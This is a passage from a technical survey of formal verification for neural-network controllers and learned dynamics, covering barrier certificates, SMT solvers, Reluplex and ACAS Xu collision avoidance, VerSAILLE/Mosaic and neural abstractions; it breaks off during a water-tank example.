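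Reducing δ doesn't help when the margin is exactly zero. To prove that x² is never negative, for example, a solver must rule out x² < 0. Loosening turns this into x² < δ, which x = 0 satisfies for every positive δ. Zero margins are common in stability proofs, which use a function that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Many tools therefore leave out a small region around the resting point and prove a slightly weaker claim.

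*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose certificates, which are functions whose properties imply that a moving system is stable or safe. Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal then try to prove those properties. *LLM2Cert* treats a delta-sat result as inconclusive, since it neither proves nor refutes the original claim. Any property the solvers neither prove nor refute goes to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a written proof.

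The comparison used 81 certificates that the full system had already proved, and gave the SMT solvers up to 15 minutes for each property. The solvers alone proved all 41 certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial ones. The polynomial result adds little information, because the solvers had already proved all 41 without Lean in the original run. The 22 failures are more informative, because all of those certificates are correct. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per property increased the number of certificates proved only from 58 to 59.

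One property the solvers could not prove is that, in a system with two state variables and a cosine, the motion always points inwards on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. Z3 and Yices do not support cosine, cvc5 ran out of time, and dReal could not start because the problem gave the variables no finite range. The Lean proof needs only one fact about cosine, that 1 + cos x₁ is never negative. The remaining terms add up to at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The circle's equation already keeps both variables between −1 and 1, so adding those bounds to the problem would not have changed the claim. With the bounds and a small enough δ, a delta-complete solver would have had to return unsat because of the 0.3 margin.

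## A car following a path: proofs without a time limit

If the motion points inwards at every point of a circle, a system that starts inside the circle never leaves it. A solver can prove this by checking only the points on the circle, without following the motion over time, so the proof holds for any length of time. The 20-step puck query covers only two seconds.

A barrier certificate extends the idea from circles to boundaries of any shape. It is a function B of the state, and the boundary consists of the states where B is zero. If B′ stands for the rate at which B changes as the system moves, B has to meet three conditions:

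```
1.   B ≤ 0     at every starting state
2.   B > 0     at every unsafe state
3.   B′ < 0    at every state where B = 0
```

Suppose a motion started at a state with B ≤ 0 and later reached an unsafe state, where B is positive. Since B changes continuously, there would be a last moment before then at which it was zero. Right after that moment B would be positive, so B′ could not have been negative at that moment, which contradicts condition 3. This argument holds for motions of any duration.

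Calculating B′ does not require solving the equations of motion. By the chain rule, it is the slope of B times the rate of change of the state. Take a constructed example with one state variable, a robot's sideways distance d from its path in metres:

```
d′ = −d + d³/4
```

The robot starts at most 1 m from the path and is unsafe at 3 m or more. Its steering pulls it back from anywhere within 2 m, but pushes it further away beyond that. A first candidate is B = d² − 6.25, which puts the boundary 2.5 m from the path on either side. B is at most −5.25 at the start and at least 2.75 in the unsafe set, so the first two conditions hold. For the third, we need

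```
B′ = 2d·d′ = −2d² + d⁴/2
```

which is about 7.03 at d = 2.5. The candidate fails and d = 2.5 is a counterexample, even though the robot is in fact safe. Moving the boundary to 1.5 m gives B = d² − 2.25. There B′ is about −1.97, all three conditions hold, and the robot never gets more than 1.5 m from its path.

The function d² on its own is a Lyapunov function, the kind used in stability proofs. Such a function is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every motion, so the system settles towards the resting point. Here d² decreases whenever d is between −2 and 2 and not zero, so a robot that starts less than 2 m from the path returns to it. Any level of a Lyapunov function that encloses the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones can also serve as a barrier. In the example, every level of d² from 1 up to (but not including) 4 works.

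Models that move in steps need a different third condition, because a step can jump over the boundary without landing on it. For these, Cao and colleagues require every state on the safe side, and not only those on the boundary, to lead to another state on the safe side. The puck with errors of up to 0.01 m meets this requirement with a sloping line that passes below the post:

```
B = y − 0.05 − x/9
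```

In one step, y rises by at most 0.01 m and x grows by at least 0.09 m, so B rises by at most 0.01 − 0.09/9, which is zero. The starting box lies on or below the line, and the whole post lies above it, since the post's centre is 0.337 m from the line. So the puck never touches the post, however many steps it takes. This proof needs a query with four variables (two coordinates and two errors), whereas the 20-step query with errors had 82. With a learned model, it would need one copy of the network instead of twenty. But the error bound has to hold everywhere below the line, and someone has to find the line.

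### The car and its controller

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* uses a barrier certificate to prove that a simulated car, steered by a neural network, stays near its path. The car moves according to

```
x′ = V·sin θ        y′ = V·cos θ        θ′ = u
```

where V is a constant speed, θ is the heading, measured clockwise from the y-axis, and u is the turning rate that the network outputs. Roboticists call this model a Dubins car. On a straight path only two numbers matter: the car's distance d to the side of the path, and the angle φ between the path and the car's heading. The paper's equations for these simplify to

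```
d′ = V·sin φ        φ′ = −u(d, φ)
```

In this study the controller is learned and the equations of motion are given. The formula for the rate of change still contains a neural network, as it would with a learned model of motion, so the solver has to handle the same kind of problem.

The network has d and φ as inputs, one hidden layer, and a tanh-shaped activation at every neuron. The researchers trained it with CMA-ES, an algorithm that tests a population of weight settings in simulation and shifts the next population towards the best of them. The score penalised distance from the path, angle error and hard steering. They trained it on a path of several straight pieces, but the proof covers a single straight line.

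The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and φ within π/16 (about 11°) of zero. It is unsafe if d leaves the range from −5 to 5 or if φ comes close to a right angle. Because everything outside this rectangle counts as unsafe, a safety proof also shows that the car never leaves the region the proof covers. Cao and colleagues use a less strict definition, which covers a motion only while it remains in the domain of interest. Under that definition, a proof over a bounded domain does not cover motions that leave the domain and later reach the unsafe set.

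### From simulations to a certificate

The researchers first look for a function W that decreases as the car moves, and choose the boundary afterwards. W is a quadratic with unknown coefficients, such as a·d² + b·d·φ + c·φ². They simulate the car from random states and require W to be positive and to decrease along the recorded motions. Substituting the recorded numbers turns each requirement into a linear inequality in the coefficients, however complicated the network is. A linear programming solver then finds suitable coefficients in one or two seconds.

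These coefficients fit the recorded motions. To cover all the other states, dReal receives this query:

```
Query 1    (d, φ) lies between the starting box and the unsafe set
           and   W′ ≥ −0.000001
```

If dReal returns a counterexample, the researchers simulate the car from that state, add the resulting inequalities and solve the linear program again. If dReal returns unsat, W falls everywhere in the region. The query leaves out the starting box because the car settles at a resting point inside it, where W′ is zero.

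What remains is to pick a level ℓ. The states with W ≤ ℓ form an ellipse, which must contain the starting box and stay clear of the unsafe set. Two more queries check this:

```
Query 2    (d, φ) lies in the starting box   and   W > ℓ
Query 3    (d, φ) lies in the unsafe set     and   W ≤ ℓ
```

If either query is sat, a binary search tries other values of ℓ. Once all three queries are unsat, B = W − ℓ is a barrier certificate, and the car stays inside the ellipse for as long as it drives.

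The study repeated the procedure 30 times for each of 12 network sizes, with new random simulations each time. These are the averages for six of the sizes:

| Hidden neurons | dReal time per run of query 1 (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 55 |
| 100 | 4 | 35 |
| 300 | 380 | 746 |
| 500 | 379 | 643 |
| 700 | 19 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 153 |

The simulations produced good candidates, since the average number of attempts never exceeded three. Run time depends only loosely on the number of neurons, and the paper attributes the slow cases to dReal's search heuristics. The repeated runs used different simulations but apparently the same weights, so the slow cases may also be due to something peculiar to the networks with 300 and 500 neurons. A network with a thousand neurons is easier to check than its size suggests, because extra neurons lengthen the formula but the region to search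 remains two-dimensional. The paper describes the study as a first attempt on a simple model and does not claim that the method scales to real vehicles.

### Fossil 2.0: a network proposes, a solver objects

This loop of proposals and counterexamples is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents a tool that automates it for seven kinds of property, including stability and safety. The user writes a short file with the equations of motion, the relevant sets, the size of the certificate network and the solver (Z3, dReal or cvc5).

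Here the certificate is itself a small neural network. Fossil trains it on sample states, with a loss that grows when B is positive at a starting state, negative at an unsafe state, or rising near the boundary. "Near" means within a thin band around B = 0, since random samples almost never fall exactly on the boundary. The solver then receives the negation of the three conditions:

```
   (starting state   and   B > 0)
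or (unsafe state     and   B ≤ 0)
or (B = 0            and   B′ ≥ 0)
```

In their account of the underlying framework, Edwards and colleagues describe two additions that make the exchange between training and solver more efficient. Training tends to produce coefficients that slow the solver down, some as small as 10⁻⁸. Fossil therefore rounds them before the check, so the proof applies to the rounded function. Because a single counterexample has little effect on training, Fossil also adds random points around it and points where the violation is worse.

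In one safety benchmark with two state variables, the first version of Fossil succeeded in one run out of ten and version 2.0 in all ten, taking seven seconds on average. On a problem with eight state variables, version 2.0 succeeded in seven runs out of ten, and each successful run took about two minutes. The certificate networks in these tests had at most 16 neurons per layer. Edwards and colleagues expect the solver to be the bottleneck, because gradient descent scales well to many dimensions and SMT solving for nonlinear arithmetic generally does not.

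Fossil can also train a controller together with the certificate. For an inverted pendulum, it took 50 seconds to find a controller and prove that the pendulum moves from any state in a large box into a small box around the upright position, and then stays close to it. The model has a second control input that changes the angle directly, which makes the task easier than on a real pendulum, where a motor can only apply torque.

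A failed run proves nothing about the system. The certificate may need a different shape, or the loop may have reached its limit, usually 25 rounds. With dReal, spurious counterexamples from delta-sat answers may also cause the loop to reject a valid certificate repeatedly, but the loop never accepts an invalid one.

### Language models as a source of candidates

A certificate can come from any source because it is checked separately. In *LLM2Cert*, a language model (gpt-5.6-sol) writes each certificate as a formula, adds a controller where the system needs one, and gets up to five attempts per system. Cao and colleagues test each candidate on a few thousand sample states before passing it to the solvers and Lean, and they return counterexamples and failed proofs to the model.

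In the system with the cosine, for example, the starting states form a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the circle of radius 1 around the origin as the boundary. This circle encloses the starting disc and excludes the unsafe disc, whose nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin. Both conditions are easy to confirm by hand, and Z3 proved them. The model also proposed the two control inputs, and cvc5 proved that they stay within their limits. The SMT solvers could not prove that the motion on the circle is inward, so that condition was left to Lean.

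*LLM2Cert* proved certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark systems, 45 of them for safety. The first proposal and first proof attempts were enough in 63 cases, and the other 18 needed feedback. It proved 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. In the successful proofs, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions and Lean settled the other 43.

The same study ran Fossil 2.0 on the 49 systems that it supports. Fossil found certificates for eight, of which five passed a recheck under exact conditions, while *LLM2Cert* proved 38. Fossil's success rate on its own benchmarks was close to 100%, so the results depend heavily on the choice of problems. They may also depend on the settings, since Fossil's user has to choose the network's shape.

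*LLM2Cert* solved 66 of the 80 systems taken from the literature and 15 of the 25 that the researchers extended or built themselves. The language model may have seen published certificates for some of the systems from the literature. But the researchers' own systems tend to have more state variables, so the gap in success rates does not show how much the model remembered. Remembering a certificate would not affect the validity of the proof, because remembered and new certificates go through the same checks.

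### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Checking a certificate everywhere may take too much computation when the system has many state variables. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate only in the region the system can reach in the near future, and repeat the check as the system moves.

Their monitor needs only the limits on the controller's outputs. From the current state, it computes a cone containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. If the cone misses the unsafe set, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it searches for the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe set and checks the certificate conditions there. Because the certificate is a ReLU network, this means solving a few linear inequalities for each linear piece. If a condition fails, a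 backup controller can take over.

The guarantee depends partly on timing. Suppose the monitor observes the system every 0.1 s and the backup controller needs h seconds of warning. A verdict can arrive up to 0.1 s after the observation it is based on, and it must remain valid for another 0.1 s, until the next verdict arrives. Each check must therefore cover the h + 0.2 s after its observation and finish within 0.1 s.

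The test case was a satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables. For a certificate network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a tool that checks all states in advance had not finished after two hours. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. It found violations, but their exact rate is uncertain because the paper's counts do not add up to the total of 323 runs for most settings. For a 16-layer network that the advance check had already shown to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A warning does not necessarily mean that a collision was coming, since the cone includes thrusts that the real controller might never choose.

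The monitor's guarantee again ends after a fixed time, so it lacks the main advantage of a barrier certificate. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the backup controller may react too late if the satellite is close to the boundary when the warning comes.

### Exact equations

All these proofs assume the equations of motion are exact, as does the satellite monitor when it computes its cone. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) trains certificate networks on samples, but the SMT queries that extend them to all states "leverage the full knowledge of the models". The paper also notes that engineers often know a system's parameters only imprecisely.

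For the car, exactness means that the speed never varies, the tyres never slip and the heading responds to the network at once. It also means that the network receives d and φ without error and adjusts the steering continuously, whereas a computer in a car would adjust it at intervals.

The robot with the single state variable moves inwards at about 0.66 m/s at its boundary of 1.5 m, so the certificate remains valid if a side wind adds less than that to d′. A steady wind that adds 0.8 m/s makes d′ positive at every distance from −1 m upwards. The robot then drifts past 3 m from every starting position, although all three conditions still hold for the equation without the wind.

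## Aircraft collision avoidance: from verified networks to verified flight

The car's safety query contained both the network and the equations of motion. Research on aircraft began with queries about the network alone and took several years to reach claims about flight.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the position and speed of its own aircraft (the ownship) with those of a nearby one (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories: a weak turn left or right at 1.5° per second, a strong turn left or right at 3° per second, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks that approximate the table and together take up less than 3 MB.

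The advisory depends on seven quantities. Five are inputs to a network: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The other two, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude, determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. As in the car study, the networks choose actions and the equations of motion are given.

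### Simplex, with splits only when needed

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3, for example, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. To look for a violation, a general SMT solver would treat each of the 300 neurons as a choice between two cases, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

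Reluplex avoids most of these choices by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that satisfy all the equations but may violate some of the variables' upper and lower bounds. It then brings one variable at a time back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can change in the direction needed to correct it without violating its own bounds, the constraints have no solution.

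Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its input b and its output f, and allows f to differ from max(0, b) for a while. The paper illustrates this with two neurons:

```
b₁ = x                   b₂ = −x
f₁ = max(0, b₁)          f₂ = max(0, b₂)          out = f₁ + f₂
```

The query is whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. All variables start at zero, so the output is too small. Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and then raises f₁ to 0.5 so that the last equation holds again. Now f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is still 0, which violates the first ReLU, so b₁ also rises to 0.5. The equations then force x to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU is already correct, because f₂ is 0, and the search ends with a solution. It never had to consider the two cases of either neuron separately. (The paper describes this network as returning its input unchanged, but the equations give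 the absolute value of x, which is the same thing only when x is not negative.)

Repairs can also repeat without making progress, so once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into the two cases for that neuron. Each split tightens the bounds on other variables, which may determine which case applies to more neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the case for all the rest.

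### Why some queries stay hard

The proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete also comes from Katz and colleagues. It translates a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

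```
1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))
```

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast verifier could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to exclude values between true and false. The original proof tries to do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε. But at x = 0.5 the sum is 0, which the condition allows. Requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½ would work, because between 0 and 1 only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it.

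*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in both halves of the proof that reachability is NP-complete, and the theorem still holds. One half has to show that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, which requires the numbers in the solution to be short enough to write down. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

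### What Reluplex proved in 2017

The first experiment compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and the commercial optimiser Gurobi. It used eight easy queries, each about whether one of a network's scores can reach a given value, and a limit of four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi answered three, Yices and MathSAT two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none. All eight queries have solutions, so this experiment measured how fast the programs find examples. Proofs that no example exists took much longer, as these six of the ten properties show:

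| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| Intruder close ahead, approaching: some turn | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h |
| Intruder close ahead, slower, moving away: some turn | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
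| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 h |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that it was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, but the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be sound, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed.

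These times are now out of date. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Reluplex's successor, which began as a complete re-implementation and now has competitors such as α,β-CROWN and nnenum. An annual competition compares such verifiers on hardware of equal cost, and teams must choose their settings before they see the final test problems. In 2025, eight teams took part, and there were 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

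Network size alone is a poor measure of progress. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out that some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only when the query covers a tiny part of the input space around one example. Their own tool covers a controller's full range of inputs, and the largest network they had verified with it had 270 ReLUs.

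### Why a correct advisory may not prevent a collision

Property 3 holds for all 42 networks tested, but this is very little evidence that flight is safe. The property covers intruders that are 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead and approaching almost head-on, with the ownship flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. The distance between them shrinks by more than 1,900 ft every second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 22 ft. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, then whatever the network advises, they will pass within 500 ft of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

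The property also describes a single run of a single network. In flight, the system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory determines which network runs next. A claim about flight has to cover the whole sequence of advisories and the aircraft's response to them. Researchers call this closed-loop verification, as opposed to open-loop verification of a network alone.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a closed-loop proof for all encounters. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, and fails if they come within 500 ft of each other at the same altitude. Bak and Tran assume that both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, with no sensor errors.

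Their method starts from the collisions and searches backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into small sets. The first attempt used 500 ft steps for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5° for heading. Together with the five possible last advisories, and the choice between a constant and a closing altitude gap, this gave 1,267,200 sets.
2. Wind the motion back by one second. If the last advisory was "strong left", for example, this means turning the ownship back by 3° and moving both aircraft back along their tracks. While an advisory stays the same, the motion is linear in the aircraft's positions and velocities, so the step is exact.
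3. Check whether the system would really have issued that advisory in the earlier state. To do this, round the state to a grid and run the network on the rounded values. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that one, so the search tries all five. It discards every grid cell where the network gives a different advisory.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells. If none are left, the collision cannot happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart in one of them, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

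Because inputs are rounded, the search only has to run the network on a finite list of them, without analyzing its internals. The method therefore works for networks of any size or type, but a safety proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. Any collision found has to be replayed on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoids it, the search starts again with a finer grid. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually ends, either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

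It usually ended within a minute, with a collision. In one case the intruder was fast and the ownship slow. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but this was too late. Another case is more worrying, because the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Developers often judge collision avoidance systems by how much they reduce collisions in simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing some collisions.

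A third collision came at the end of a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advisory had switched from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder crossed the line directly behind the ownship. The angle that describes the intruder's position jumps from −180° to 180° at that line, so one of the network's inputs went from one end of its range to the other even though the aircraft had hardly moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

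They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. With speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found a collision in the original system at 964 ft/s. The proof checks the distance only once a second, which leaves the same gap between samples as in the puck query. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 ft/s each can cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

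Simulation would have found some of these problems. Developers had tested the original design in 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own ideal assumptions. Each batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but all 100 batches together produced only about seven when the altitude gap was closing. The fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 ft/s, less than half the 964 ft/s in the collision that the backward search found.

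### A property of the network that does imply safety

Teuber and colleagues return to queries about the network alone, but they derive the property from a proof about the motion. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine computation with continuous motion. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of the program α, which may contain differential equations, free choices and loops that repeat any number of times.

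The VerSAILLE method starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines the set of permitted actions in each state. The first step is to prove, with a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, that a controller that always stays within the envelope can never cause a collision. Published proofs of this kind already exist for some systems, including aircraft. The second step is to show that the network chooses only permitted actions.

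Their running example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap p between the cars and the rate v at which the gap changes, which is negative when they are getting closer. The network chooses a, the rate at which v changes, at least every 0.1 s:

```
p′ = v        v′ = a        −100 ≤ a ≤ 100
```

Full braking is a = 100. (The paper's sign for a varies; here positive means braking. It gives no units, but in metres and seconds full braking would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the numbers only serve to demonstrate the method.)

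With full braking, a car that approaches at speed v needs a distance of v²/200 before it stops getting closer. The envelope is built around the condition

```
p > 0   and   p ≥ v²/200
```

which is an invariant: if it is true now and the controller chooses a permitted action, it stays true. The states that satisfy it correspond to the safe side of a barrier certificate. Full braking is always permitted. Any other action is permitted if the car could still stop in time after following it for 0.1 s:

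```
p + 0.1·v + 0.005·a  >  (v + 0.1·a)² / 200
```

If the cars stop getting closer before the 0.1 s is over, the gap is smallest partway through the interval, and it must also be positive at that point.

Suppose the gap is 5 and v is −25. The car needs a distance of 3.125 to stop, so it is still safe. If it coasts for 0.1 s, the gap shrinks to 2.5 while the stopping distance stays at 3.125, so a crash becomes unavoidable. Coasting is therefore forbidden in this state. Solving the inequality for a shows that the network must command braking of at least about 21.6.

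The query for the verifier is whether the network ever breaks the rule:

```
p > 0   and   p ≥ v²/200   and   a = network(p, v)   and   a is not permitted
```

This query contains one copy of the network and no equations of motion. If it is unsat, the car is safe for an unlimited time, because the car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and every action of the network preserves the invariant. To make this argument rigorous, Teuber and colleagues construct a program in differential dynamic logic that behaves exactly like the network, and prove that the envelope permits everything the program does.

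The "unlimited" claim applies only to motion that stays within the range the verifier checked, which was gaps up to 100 and values of v between −200 and 200. If the gap grows beyond 100, the proof doesn't cover what happens when the follower catches up again.

### Mosaic: splitting the work between two kinds of solver

The query contains v² and other products, but network verifiers such as Marabou and nnenum accept only linear constraints. General SMT solvers accept polynomials but cannot handle so many neurons. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which uses both kinds of tool.

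Mosaic first approximates each curve with straight lines. For example, every state that satisfies p ≥ v²/200 also satisfies p ≥ −0.25·v − 3.125, whose boundary is a line that touches the parabola at v = −25. Mosaic then divides the input space into regions with straight edges and sends each region to a network verifier, together with all the outputs that would be unsafe there. The cruise control example needs 20 queries. For one of the aircraft networks discussed below, multiplying out the formula could produce up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, while Mosaic needs about 19,000 queries.

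The straight lines can cause false alarms. With p = 5.7 and v = −35, the linear condition is true, but the car needs a distance of 6.125 to stop. This state lies outside the invariant, so it doesn't matter what the network does there.

Mosaic detects false alarms using the fact that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Every counterexample lies in a region where the network reduces to a formula such as a = c₁·p + c₂·v + c₃. Mosaic replaces the network with this formula and gives the original polynomial conditions to Z3. The resulting query has only two free variables, p and v, however large the network is. There are finitely many pieces and polynomial arithmetic is decidable, so the method always reaches a correct verdict eventually.

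The larger of the two cruise control networks had four layers of 64 neurons. Mosaic found that the network chose forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from some of those states ended in crashes. The researchers trained it further, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds of retraining, they could prove it safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

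They also gave both versions of the network to general solvers, with a limit of 12 hours:

| Solver | Before retraining (unsafe) | After retraining (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | counterexample, 87 s | proof, 124 s |
| Z3 | "unknown", 510 s | "unknown", 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown", 2,550 s | "unknown", 2,269 s |
| dReal, cvc5, MathSAT | no answer in 12 h | no answer in 12 h |
| Mathematica | failed, apparently out of memory | failed, apparently out of memory |

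In the earlier car study, dReal took less than a minute on average for a network with 1,000 neurons, nearly four times as many. Those neurons were all in one hidden layer, which probably made the problem easier, though the queries also differ in other ways.

Tools that follow the motion forward in time did little better. Teuber and colleagues tried four, and only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car with the retrained network is safe for the first 0.1 seconds, and the proof covered only 0.009% of the states that Mosaic covered.

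Another of their experiments shows that good test results are not enough to establish safety. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it completed an evaluation of 30,000 time steps without crashing. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures require particular sequences of gusts, which are extremely rare when the wind is random.

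### Vertical advisories

Teuber and colleagues studied networks that advise the pilot to climb or descend. These networks belong to the same family of systems as ACAS Xu but are not the ones Bak and Tran studied, so the results neither confirm nor repair theirs. Each previous advisory has its own network, with 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues took the control envelope from a proof by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, and their analysis covered intruders in level flight.

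Two of the eight networks, the ones that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend", were safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes. For "do not climb", linear approximation alone would have produced false alarms, so the exact check with Z3 was necessary. The other six networks were unsafe. For each of these, Mosaic took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list every region of failure, finding between 5,259 and 49,428. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then switches the advice to a descent at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

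The two positive results don't show that a whole flight is safe. If the network for "do not climb" advises a descent, the network for descending takes over at the next decision, and that network is one of the six unsafe ones. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, as the proof by Jeannin and colleagues does. When the researchers allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had been safe.

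### Pilots, sensors and the other aircraft

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, pilots who respond instantly and an intruder that never turns. The system fails even under these ideal conditions, which strengthens their negative result. But a real intruder may turn and a real pilot needs time to react, so the same assumptions weaken their positive result. They mention an earlier method that can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. Its safety proof, however, was for a simpler system with smaller networks and fixed speeds, and took 227 hours of processor time.

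The model for vertical advisories gives the pilot somewhat more freedom. An advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more permits any faster climb too, but the pilot must accelerate towards the advised range at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or a third for the strongest advisories. None of this analysis covers a pilot who ignores the advisory.

Since no proof can ensure that people and aircraft behave as the model assumes, the system has to check this during operation. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such checks from a model in differential dynamic logic. Each check is a formula that relates the values of the variables before and after a step, and a computer can evaluate it while the system runs. One such check is the rule for permitted accelerations. VerSAILLE proves in advance that the network always obeys this rule, but a car could also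 test each acceleration just before carrying it out and brake if the test fails.

The same kind of formula can check whether the motion matches the model. Suppose the gap is 50, v is −20 and the network chooses a = 0. According to the model, after 0.1 s the gap should be 48 and v should still be −20. If the sensors report a gap of 47.95 and a v of −21, the front car must have slowed down, which the model rules out. The monitor can then raise an alarm and hand control to the emergency brake.

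Real measurements never match a prediction exactly, so the monitor has to tolerate small differences, and the safety proof must allow for differences of that size. The monitor also detects a departure only after it happens. In this example, plenty of room is left to brake. But the proof that full braking prevents a crash also assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies if the front car continues to slow down.

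## A motion predictor checked against known equations

A safety proof needs a bound on the model's error, which usually has to come from data. But if engineers know the equations for the true dynamics f, a solver can prove a bound that holds for every state in a region.

Even when the equations are known, a network N may be preferable. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which makes it easier to analyse than equations with roots, sines or exponentials. A network can also output a whole trajectory in one run, so a planner doesn't have to solve the equations step by step.

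Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, in *Neural Abstractions*, a conference paper from 2022, call N a neural abstraction of f if the gap between the two is at most ε everywhere in a region X. The solver searches for a state that breaks this rule:

```
Claim    ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε     for every x in X
Query    x in X   and   ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε
```

The double bars stand for the size of the gap, for example its largest coordinate. If the query is unsat, ε is a proven model error bound.

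One of their test systems is a water tank with a constant inflow and an outflow that increases with the water level x. The level changes at the rate f(x) = 1.5 − √x. For levels between 0.5 and 1.5, a constructed network with two hidden neurons comes close to this:

```
N(x) = 1.08 − 0.58·max(0, x) + 0.13·max(0, x − 1)
```

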